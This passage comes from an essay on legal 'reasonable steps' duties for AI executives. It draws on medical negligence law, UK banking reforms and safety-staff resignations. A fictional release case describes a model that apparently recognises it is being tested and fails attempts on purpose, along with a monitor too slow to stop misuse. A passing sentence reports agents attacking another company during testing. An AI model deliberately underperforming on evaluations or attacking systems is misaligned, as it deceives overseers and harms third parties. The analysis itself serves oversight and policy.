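His example of a practice that failed came from a case about Hong Kong solicitors. Nearly all of them paid the seller's solicitor for their clients' property in return for a promise to send the documents later. One seller's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Hong Kong, held in 1984 that the practice was negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

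### Would the same rule work for AI?

The argument for extending *Bolam* to AI executives is that judges are no better at choosing between schools of AI safety than between schools of psychiatry. The PRA already allowed for some disagreement when it judged Carlos Abarca of TSB against a "range of reasonable responses". Without such a range, an executive who followed respectable advice could lose their career because a judge later preferred different advice.

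But *Bolam* depends heavily on the word "responsible". Doctors pass examinations and answer to a regulator that can stop them practising. They also treat enough patients that a bad practice eventually shows up in the results. AI safety has no licence to practise, and no series of catastrophes to show which school was right. Even who belongs to the field is unsettled, since LEAP's experts include about as many economists as computer scientists.

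The supporting body can also be very small. In *Defreitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of 11 spinal specialists out of more than 1,000 surgeons. A large AI developer could find 11 supporters of a release among its own staff, so *Bolam* on its own would protect almost any decision.

If a court disregarded everyone the company pays, it would lose the opinions of many of the people who know the newest models best. Employees also sometimes say things that don't suit their employer. Fortune (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, as saying in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A sensible court would give more weight to opinions that go against the speaker's financial interest than to those that serve it.

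*Bolitho* suits AI better because it looks at the reasoning behind an opinion rather than the number of experts who share it. Suppose an adviser says that a model cannot attack a well-defended network because it failed to do so in a test. If the testers allowed it only a few attempts, the conclusion does not follow, however eminent the adviser. Another adviser might check that the testers had tried hard, then reach the same conclusion but limit it to the next three months. That opinion could satisfy *Bolitho* even if most experts disagreed. The same requirement applies to warnings. An adviser who says only that any advanced model might kill everyone has given no particular reason to delay this one.

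### Choosing the advisers

The FCA expects a manager who lacks expertise to obtain independent expert opinion where appropriate. Company law is more specific about when a director may rely on an expert. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert if the company chose that expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. New Zealand's Companies Act 1993 protects directors only if they make proper inquiry when the circumstances call for it and do not know that their reliance is unwarranted. These rules already apply to directors of AI companies incorporated in those places, but they concern duties under company law and create no duty to the public over a model's release.

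Choosing experts carefully matters because an executive who asks enough people can get almost any answer. Suppose 30 per cent of qualified experts would approve a release. If the executive picks three at random, the chance that all three approve is under 3 per cent. If the executive asks ten, the chance that at least three approve is about 62 per cent, and the executive can then show the board only three who approve. The board would see three favourable letters in either case, so it needs to know how many people the executive asked.

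The executive can reduce the risk of choosing advisers for their views by naming them before learning those views, or by letting independent directors choose them. At least one adviser should come from the side likely to object. Each should see the unredacted evidence, and the company should not be able to veto what they tell the board. Independence from the company is not enough if the advisers all share the same assumptions, for example because they trained in the same laboratory.

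An executive can hardly do without outside opinion when the company's own specialists disagree, or when everyone who supports the release stands to gain from it. Outside opinion can also reveal that people agree for different reasons. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic that its risk was low, but attributed this mainly to its models' limited abilities.

### Overruling the safety team

No reasonable-steps rule requires an executive to accept the safety team's advice. The team may have misread a test or ignored the harm delay would cause, and the executive is responsible for the decision. The danger is that the executive overrules the team because it has not proved its case.

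Experts disagreed before the space shuttle *Challenger* was launched in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, because rubber seals might fail. Their data were inconclusive, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the presidential commission that at the pre-launch meeting they had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

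AI safety staff will often be in the engineers' position, since tests for rare dangers seldom prove anything. An executive who overrules them should therefore be able to say which step in their reasoning is wrong, not just point out that it is uncertain. The board should receive the team's objection in the team's own words, because directors who see only the executive's summary cannot judge whether the executive's answer deals with the objection.

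### When a resignation is a warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was resigning. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He argued that their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build self-improving AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested.

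That sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but his statement was not specific enough to tell an executive which model to withhold or which test to repeat. Anthropic replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. Coxon's complaint was that Anthropic's safeguards are not enough, and pointing to them does not answer it.

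The response of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may matter more in law. Stanciuc reports that he agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But he judged current models to be low-risk, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The two views are consistent because the first is about systems that do not exist yet, so his statement is poor evidence that releasing a current model was unreasonable. If Anthropic later built a superintelligent system, however, its executives could not claim that they had never been told it lacked a plan for aligning one.

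David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic in October that the company rushes from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

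Robinson's criticism comes closer to legal notice because it concerns how the company produces the evidence its executives rely on. It resembles the warning to Tony Gibson's board that the port's safety figures were probably wrong. It does not show that any of the 12 reports was misleading, but a competent executive would want to find out whether a launch date had cut any test short and whether anyone had been refused more time. An executive who checked and found nothing would have a good answer to the criticism, but one who only made a general statement about improving safety would not.

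Some resignations give an executive almost nothing to check. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026 and published a letter that referred to the poets Rilke and William Stafford. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* calls the letter cryptic. The company could still have asked him privately what he meant. A senior safety employee who leaves for reasons of conscience may know something the executive does not, and an interview takes little time.

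Staff departures also change the advice an executive receives. If four of a company's ten safety specialists oppose a release and two of them resign, the share opposed falls from 40 to 25 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new. An executive should therefore check who has left before reporting that agreement among the staff has grown.

California's SB 53 now makes it harder for executives to miss dissent inside the company. Large frontier developers must give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company must pass those reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing. The law does not make an executive personally liable for ignoring a report, but there would be a record of what the executive had received.

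### What agreement cannot settle

Experts can agree that a risk deserves testing while disagreeing about how large it is. The UN panel did so in its September brief, concluding that although the probability of losing control is uncertain, "risk management requires far greater attention and resources" (quoted in Wright). After that, an executive could hardly defend failing to test for the danger by citing the sceptics, since many of them also want more oversight.

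Science cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers behind the survey of 272 experts, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as intolerable. He is probably right, but governments and regulators, not forecasters, set those industries' limits, after deciding how much danger the public should bear in return for electricity and flights.

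The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her baby had a 9 to 10 per cent chance of getting stuck at the shoulders during birth. Her doctor did not tell her this because the doctor thought serious harm was unlikely and that women who knew would choose a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that *Bolam* does not govern what doctors tell patients about risk. Medical opinion can establish how likely the harm is, but the patient decides whether to accept the risk, so her doctor must tell her about any risk that a reasonable person in her position would think significant.

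A developer cannot ask for consent from everyone its model might hurt. A legislature could decide on their behalf by setting a limit on the risk, as legislatures do for other dangerous industries. Until one does, the executive has to choose how much risk other people will bear, and that choice remains the executive's even when experts inform it.

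## What would reasonable steps look like for one release decision?

The case in this section and the law that governs it are fictional, and no real AI executive is under a duty like the one described here. Suppose a country has imposed a duty modelled on the UK duty of responsibility on executives of AI developers, with the burden of proof on the regulator. One rule requires developers to maintain adequate safeguards against the use of their models in major cyberattacks.

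### The release

A company was ready to release a new model. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards for any model that took over a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. The new model succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts.

An outside evaluator read the transcripts and found that in 6 of the 11 failed attempts, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The evaluator suspected that the model sometimes failed on purpose. The safety lead asked for eight more weeks: two to repeat the test many more times, four to build a simulated network that looked more like a real one, and two for outsiders to attack the safeguards. Each week of delay would cost about $10 million in lost sales. A rival had released a model with similar scores three weeks earlier, and nobody had reported any harm from it.

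The executive responsible for releases discussed this with the safety lead, the head of research and the head of sales. The head of research thought the remarks meant nothing, because models often make them. The executive allowed two weeks for repeated tests, which brought the total to 47 successes in 100 attempts. The executive added an automated monitor to flag suspicious use, told staff to review each alert within 24 hours, and released the model.

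Five weeks later, criminals used the model to break into a hospital group's network, and patients died. The monitor had flagged the criminals' account within an hour, but nobody opened the alert for another 17 hours. The company closed the account, but the criminals opened others and attacked a second hospital group two days later, before anyone had decided to withdraw the model.

The minutes of the release meeting read: "Capability below threshold. Monitoring added. Comparable model already on market. Approved." The board received the same four sentences. The company accepts that its safeguards were inadequate, so the only dispute is whether the executive took reasonable steps.

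### Judging each step

The three comparators give different verdicts on the same conduct.

| Step | Industry practice | Published frameworks | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as below the threshold | Adequate | Adequate under the company's policy, doubtful under the EU code | Divided |
| Questions asked | Inadequate | No clear verdict | Inadequate |
| People consulted | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate |
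| Two weeks' delay and a monitor | Adequate | Adequate under the company's policy | Divided on the delay, critical of the slow reviews |
| Plan for withdrawal | No clear practice | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Written record | Adequate | Doubtful | Inadequate |

The executive knew that the first 20 attempts were consistent with a true success rate of between 23 and 68 per cent. The extra 80 narrowed the range to between 37 and 57 per cent, which still included the threshold. They did not address the evaluator's concern, because they used the same simulated network, and a model that had recognised it once could do so again. If only three of the 53 failures were deliberate, the model could have succeeded in half its attempts.

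Other developers release models that score below their own thresholds, and the company's policy required nothing more. The EU's code of practice calls for a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the evaluations, and a score of 47 per cent leaves little margin below a threshold of 50. Experts could reasonably disagree about what the remarks meant.

The executive asked whether the model was below the threshold and whether monitoring would cover the remaining risk. Nobody asked whether the model mentioned tests more often when it failed, though an analyst could have checked this in an afternoon from transcripts the company already had. The model mentioned tests in 29 of the 53 failed attempts (55 per cent) and in 9 of the 47 successful ones (19 per cent).

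That difference would have shown that the head of research's explanation was incomplete. It would not have proved that the model was failing on purpose, because failed attempts may have lasted longer and given the model more chances to make such a remark. Leading developers and outside evaluators already check for this problem, so even industry practice counts against the executive. Many published policies give no clear answer, because they do not commit companies to drawing out a model's full abilities.

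**Whom the executive consulted.** Hiring an outside evaluator matched what the leading developers do, but the executive never spoke to the evaluator. The head of research may have been right about the remarks, but gave no reason that would satisfy the *Bolitho* requirement for a logical basis. The head of sales could explain the cost of delay but had no expertise on the risk. Making the decision in a meeting does not excuse the executive, since the FCA wrote in its 2016 consultation on the UK duty that senior managers are accountable for their individual contributions to collective decisions.

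**Which safeguards the executive chose.** Refusing the other six weeks of work would probably attract the most criticism in the press, but it is the easiest part of the decision to defend, because competent people could disagree about whether that work was worth $60 million. The rival's release is a weaker defense. The FCA refused to list the management of competing priorities among its considerations, partly to avoid suggesting that managers could escape liability just by showing that they had competing priorities.

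The monitor is harder to defend. The model's successful test attempts had taken about six hours, so an attacker could finish long before the 24-hour deadline for reviewing an alert. The executive had both numbers but did not compare them. Checking the decision against industry practice or company policy would not reveal this fault, because monitoring is common in the industry and went beyond what the policy required at this level. Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction would still agree that a safeguard has to work faster than the attack it is meant to stop.

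The executive had set no conditions for withdrawing the model and had authorised nobody else to withdraw it. Developers disclose too little about their internal arrangements for us to identify a common practice, but most published policies give conditions for halting deployment. The UK duty also covers stopping a breach, so a regulator could treat the two-day delay before the second attack as a separate failing.

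**What the executive wrote down.** The company published a safety report much like its competitors'. Neither the report nor the minutes mentioned the evaluator's suspicion or the safety lead's request, so the board could not have known there was anything to discuss.

On these facts the regulator should probably win, because the executive could easily have counted the remarks, sped up the reviews and given somebody the power to withdraw the model, but did none of these. A careful colleague could have listed all three steps on the day of release, so the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. If the regulator relied only on the executive's refusal to allow the full eight weeks, it should probably lose.

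The executive might reply that the criminals would have used the rival's model instead. The UK wording refers to steps a manager could reasonably be expected to take "to avoid" the breach, and does not expressly require proof that those steps would have worked. The reply would therefore probably do more to reduce the penalty than to defeat the case.

The executive also had better options than choosing between two weeks and eight. The company could have released the model to vetted customers while the safety lead finished the work, or released it to everyone with staff reviewing alerts within the hour. Either would probably have been a reasonable response, even if criminals had still found a way to misuse the model.

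### What belongs in the decision record

A useful record for this release would fit on two pages:

- The test result with its range and its main weakness: 47 successes in 100, consistent with a true rate of 37 to 57 per cent, on a network the model may recognise.
- The total number of attempts, including any that the company left out of the score.
- The safety lead's and the evaluator's objections in their own words, with the executive's answer to each.
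- Everyone the executive consulted, what they advised and what they stood to gain.
- The options the executive rejected, including release to vetted customers, and the reasons.
- An estimate of the risk and the figure that would have changed the decision. If an attack might cost $2 billion, for example, six more weeks would be worth their $60 million under the Hand formula if they cut its probability by 3 percentage points.
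- How quickly each safeguard works, beside how quickly the harm could happen.
- What would trigger withdrawal, and who can order it when the executive is asleep.
- The date on which the approval lapses unless somebody renews it.

The record is useful mainly because it makes the executive think before the release. Anyone filling in the line about speed would have had to write "24 hours" beside "six hours". The executive should finish the record before the release and not change it afterwards, except to add later information as dated notes.

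The number of attempts matters because a company could keep repeating a test until it gets the score it wants. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent has about a 41 per cent chance of scoring below half in 20 attempts. Over three such rounds, the chance of falling below the threshold at least once is about 80 per cent.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the company had not hired an outside evaluator, the executive would not have received the warning. Industry practice, which was the executive's best defence, would count against them if comparable companies routinely hired one. But the regulator's case would be harder to prove, because it would have to show what a competent evaluator would have noticed. It could do that here because the transcripts survived. If the company had deleted them, the executive might escape a penalty by having commissioned less work and kept less evidence.

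**A breached internal threshold.** Suppose the model had succeeded in 53 attempts out of 100. The true rate could then be from 43 to 63 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the original range, so the evidence of danger would hardly have changed. But the executive's legal position would be much worse, because the company had said in advance that such a model needed stronger safeguards. Releasing it without them would now be unreasonable under all three comparators. The executive could still argue that the company had replaced a required safeguard with a better one, but a slow monitor would not count as better. The rival's release would help only if the policy allowed for it and the executive had met the policy's conditions.

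**An earlier near miss.** Suppose the company had released a model six months earlier that scored 40 per cent on the same test. A security firm, working with a client's permission, soon used that model to take over a real network, which the company's staff had thought it couldn't do. Nobody was hurt, and the company didn't change the test. The executive would then have had specific reason to think the test understated what models could do, but would have spent two weeks repeating the same test anyway. What rivals did would matter little, because they had not received the same warning. Even with faster alerts, a full public release after two weeks might be unreasonable. A near miss that revealed nothing about this test, such as a leaked password, would change the result much less.

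If the company had given the model only to its own engineers, outside criminals could not have used it unless they stole it or got into the company's systems. The case for eight weeks of work on customer misuse would be much weaker, and the rival's release would be nearly irrelevant. But the evaluator's suspicion would matter more, because a model that deliberately fails tests might also misbehave when it has access to the company's systems. The executive would need to limit that access and monitor the model's own actions, which monitoring designed to catch criminal customers would not cover.

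If the model then broke into a hospital by itself, the invented law might not apply. The law covers the *use* of a model in a cyberattack, and a lawyer could argue that nobody had used it. If the company had not breached the law, the executive would not be liable. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a legislature would be unwise to limit the company's obligations to public releases.

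### Four ways to write the standard

A legislature could tell the regulator to judge only whether the executive gathered evidence, heard objections and gave reasons. The executive in the case would fail that test. But if they had met the evaluator, seen and recorded the 55 and 19 per cent figures, and still released the model with the same 24-hour reviews, their process would look much better, even though the decision would be worse because they knew more about the danger. The UK standard avoids this problem because the regulator also considers whether the manager reached a reasonable conclusion.

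Alternatively, the law could require a few minimum steps and leave the rest to judgment. These might include an outside evaluation, a written answer to every objection from the safety lead, a timed trial of how staff handle alerts, and a named person who can withdraw the model at any hour. The regulator could prove that a step was skipped without calling experts to debate the danger. An executive who took every step could still be liable for an unreasonable decision, so companies would have less reason to treat the minimum as enough. The steps would also go out of date more slowly than a requirement to run a particular test.

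An approved code could also specify the tests and thresholds. If the code adopted the company's 50 per cent threshold and gave full safe-harbour protection, this executive would probably escape liability. If the code instead required stronger safeguards whenever the range of plausible results included the threshold, the executive would have breached it. The outcome would depend on how the code was drafted before the model existed.

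Fixed steps plus judgment seem the best of these options while the science is unsettled, because they give executives clear notice of the basics without assuming that anyone can write a complete list. The remaining option is to make executives prove that their steps were reasonable, a requirement that Britain passed into law and later dropped.

### The presumption of responsibility

The idea began with a Treasury consultation paper, and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards developed it. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission complained that senior bankers blamed ignorance or collective decisions for failures under their leadership. It called the excuse of collective decisions "the Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects turn out to be guilty.

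The government had proposed a presumption that directors of failed banks should not work in such a role again. The commission thought this too blunt and too narrow. It wanted regulators to be able to punish a senior banker who could not show they had taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent a failing or reduce its effects. Regulators would first have to win a case against the bank and show that the banker had a directly relevant responsibility.

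Parliament enacted a version of the commission's proposal in the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*. If a bank broke a relevant requirement, the senior manager responsible for that activity was guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The Act was milder than the proposal because it omitted the word "all", but harsher because it required only a breach by the bank, not a completed case against it.

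The presumption was due to take effect on 7 March 2016. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (October 2015) announced plans to extend the regime from banking to the whole financial industry and drop the presumption. The existing regime covered fewer than 1,000 banks, building societies and credit unions. The extension would add nearly 60,000 firms, most of them much smaller than banks. The Treasury argued that reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for small firms, including credit unions that relied on volunteers, and that one rule for everyone would be fairer and more consistent.

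The government amended the start date so that the presumption never came into force. The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* then deleted the managers' defence and required the regulator to prove that a manager had not taken reasonable steps. This is the duty of responsibility that applies today.

Size does not fully explain the change, since Parliament could have kept the presumption for large banks. A minister, Harriett Baldwin, told the Commons that keeping it only for them would raise "serious questions of fairness and competition", according to Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [Lords]* (2016). The regulators' support also mattered. Andrew Tyrie, who had chaired the commission, said it surprised several members of his committee and that many of them would have taken a different position without it.

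Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, had explained his support in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015). Banks were asking him which documents would prove that a manager had acted reasonably, and he feared they would concentrate on building a legal defence. He mocked this attitude with the line "If the CRO is alive, that is a tick in that box", referring to a bank's chief risk officer. He also mentioned lawyers' human rights concerns, but gave them less weight because Parliament had taken legal advice. Tracey McDermott, the FCA's acting chief executive, said that the presumption was "never a panacea" and that the industry's focus on it risked distracting managers from the rest of the reforms.

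Critics suspected that the banks had lobbied successfully. John Mann, a committee member, put this to Bailey, who agreed that he had met banks and their lawyers but denied that they had won. Lord McFall, another former member of the commission, made a stronger argument in the Lords. Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015) records his account of an earlier investigation at UBS, in which regulators could not find anyone to hold responsible because "the trail went cold". He thought regulators would face the same difficulty of proof under the new duty. Lord Gold replied that making defendants prove their innocence was "a lazy way of dealing with a problem", and that Parliament should give regulators better powers to find evidence.

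Bailey insisted that the substance of the duty had not changed. That was true of the steps expected of managers, but the burden of proof decides the result when evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Clear statements of responsibilities make it easier to identify the right manager, but they do not show what that manager did.

In the AI case, reversing the burden of proof would probably not change the original result, because the transcripts and minutes already show what went wrong. It could change the result if the company had hired no evaluator and kept no transcripts, because the regulator could not then prove what the executive had missed, nor could the executive prove that the tests had been good enough. McFall's argument is therefore stronger for AI than it was for banking, because developers control most of the evidence about their models. The Treasury's argument about small firms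 is weaker, because a legislature could limit the duty to the few companies that build the most advanced models.

But fully reversing the burden of proof would also punish executives for honest uncertainty. Nobody can yet show how often some tests miss a danger, so a careful executive might fail to prove that relying on them was reasonable. A narrower rule could require the executive to produce the decision record and explain any minimum step they left out, while the regulator proved everything else. That would deal with missing evidence, and an executive would not be found guilty just because the science is unfinished.

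We can't judge from Britain's experience how well a presumption would work, because no manager ever had to rebut one. Bailey's evidence about banks' preparations is useful, but the rule he opposed was not the only reason for paperwork. TSB compiled its 972-page memorandum in 2018, when the burden of proof was already on the regulator.

### Fair warning, paperwork and blindfolds

Executives with a duty to take "reasonable steps" get little warning of what the law requires. The FCA declined to set out examples for particular types of firm. It also rejected a minimum level of seriousness for enforcement, preferring to consider each breach, the manager's seniority and whether action would be proportionate.

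The objection is stronger for some parts of the AI case than for others. The executive had fair warning that somebody needed to answer the evaluator and that an alert was useless if nobody read it in time, but much less warning that two weeks was too short, if it was. A regulator could allow for that difference by basing its first cases on ignored information and basic omissions, and by publishing its reasoning before it penalised anyone over a closer judgment. Fixed minimum steps would give executives still more warning.

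The fear of defensive paperwork is well founded. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that banks' systems for controlling risk had partly become a box-ticking exercise in which "processes were followed, but judgement was absent". An AI executive could similarly ask lawyers to fill a record with warnings covering every possible outcome. The regulator should give no credit for length and should look for statements that could turn out to be wrong. "Staff will open 95 per cent of alerts within an hour" is useful, unlike "We will monitor risks appropriately", because the company can check it in the first week.

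Executives might also respond by writing nothing down, or by holding the difficult conversation over the phone. Requiring a short record would discourage this, especially if the regulator could treat a missing record as a failing. Lawyers would still influence the wording, but the executive would have to state the safety lead's objection and answer it.

The most worrying possibility is that executives will avoid tests that might produce bad news. The commission thought bankers had done something similar. It wrote that they knew they would not be punished for what they could not see and "promptly donned the ...". Executives have the same incentive in the version of the AI case without an evaluator, because the executive who commissioned less work is harder to convict.

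A law that covers what an executive should have known reduces that incentive, and compulsory outside evaluation reduces it further. The regulator could also impose a lower penalty on an executive whose own tests revealed the problem and who acted on it promptly. The commission recommended leniency for banks that quickly reported and corrected minor, inadvertent breaches, so that fear would not stop them from sharing information. A hospital attack is not minor, but the company could have reported the doubtful test result weeks earlier, before anyone was hurt. Executives are more likely to report such results if the regulator has shown that it treats reporting more leniently than concealment.
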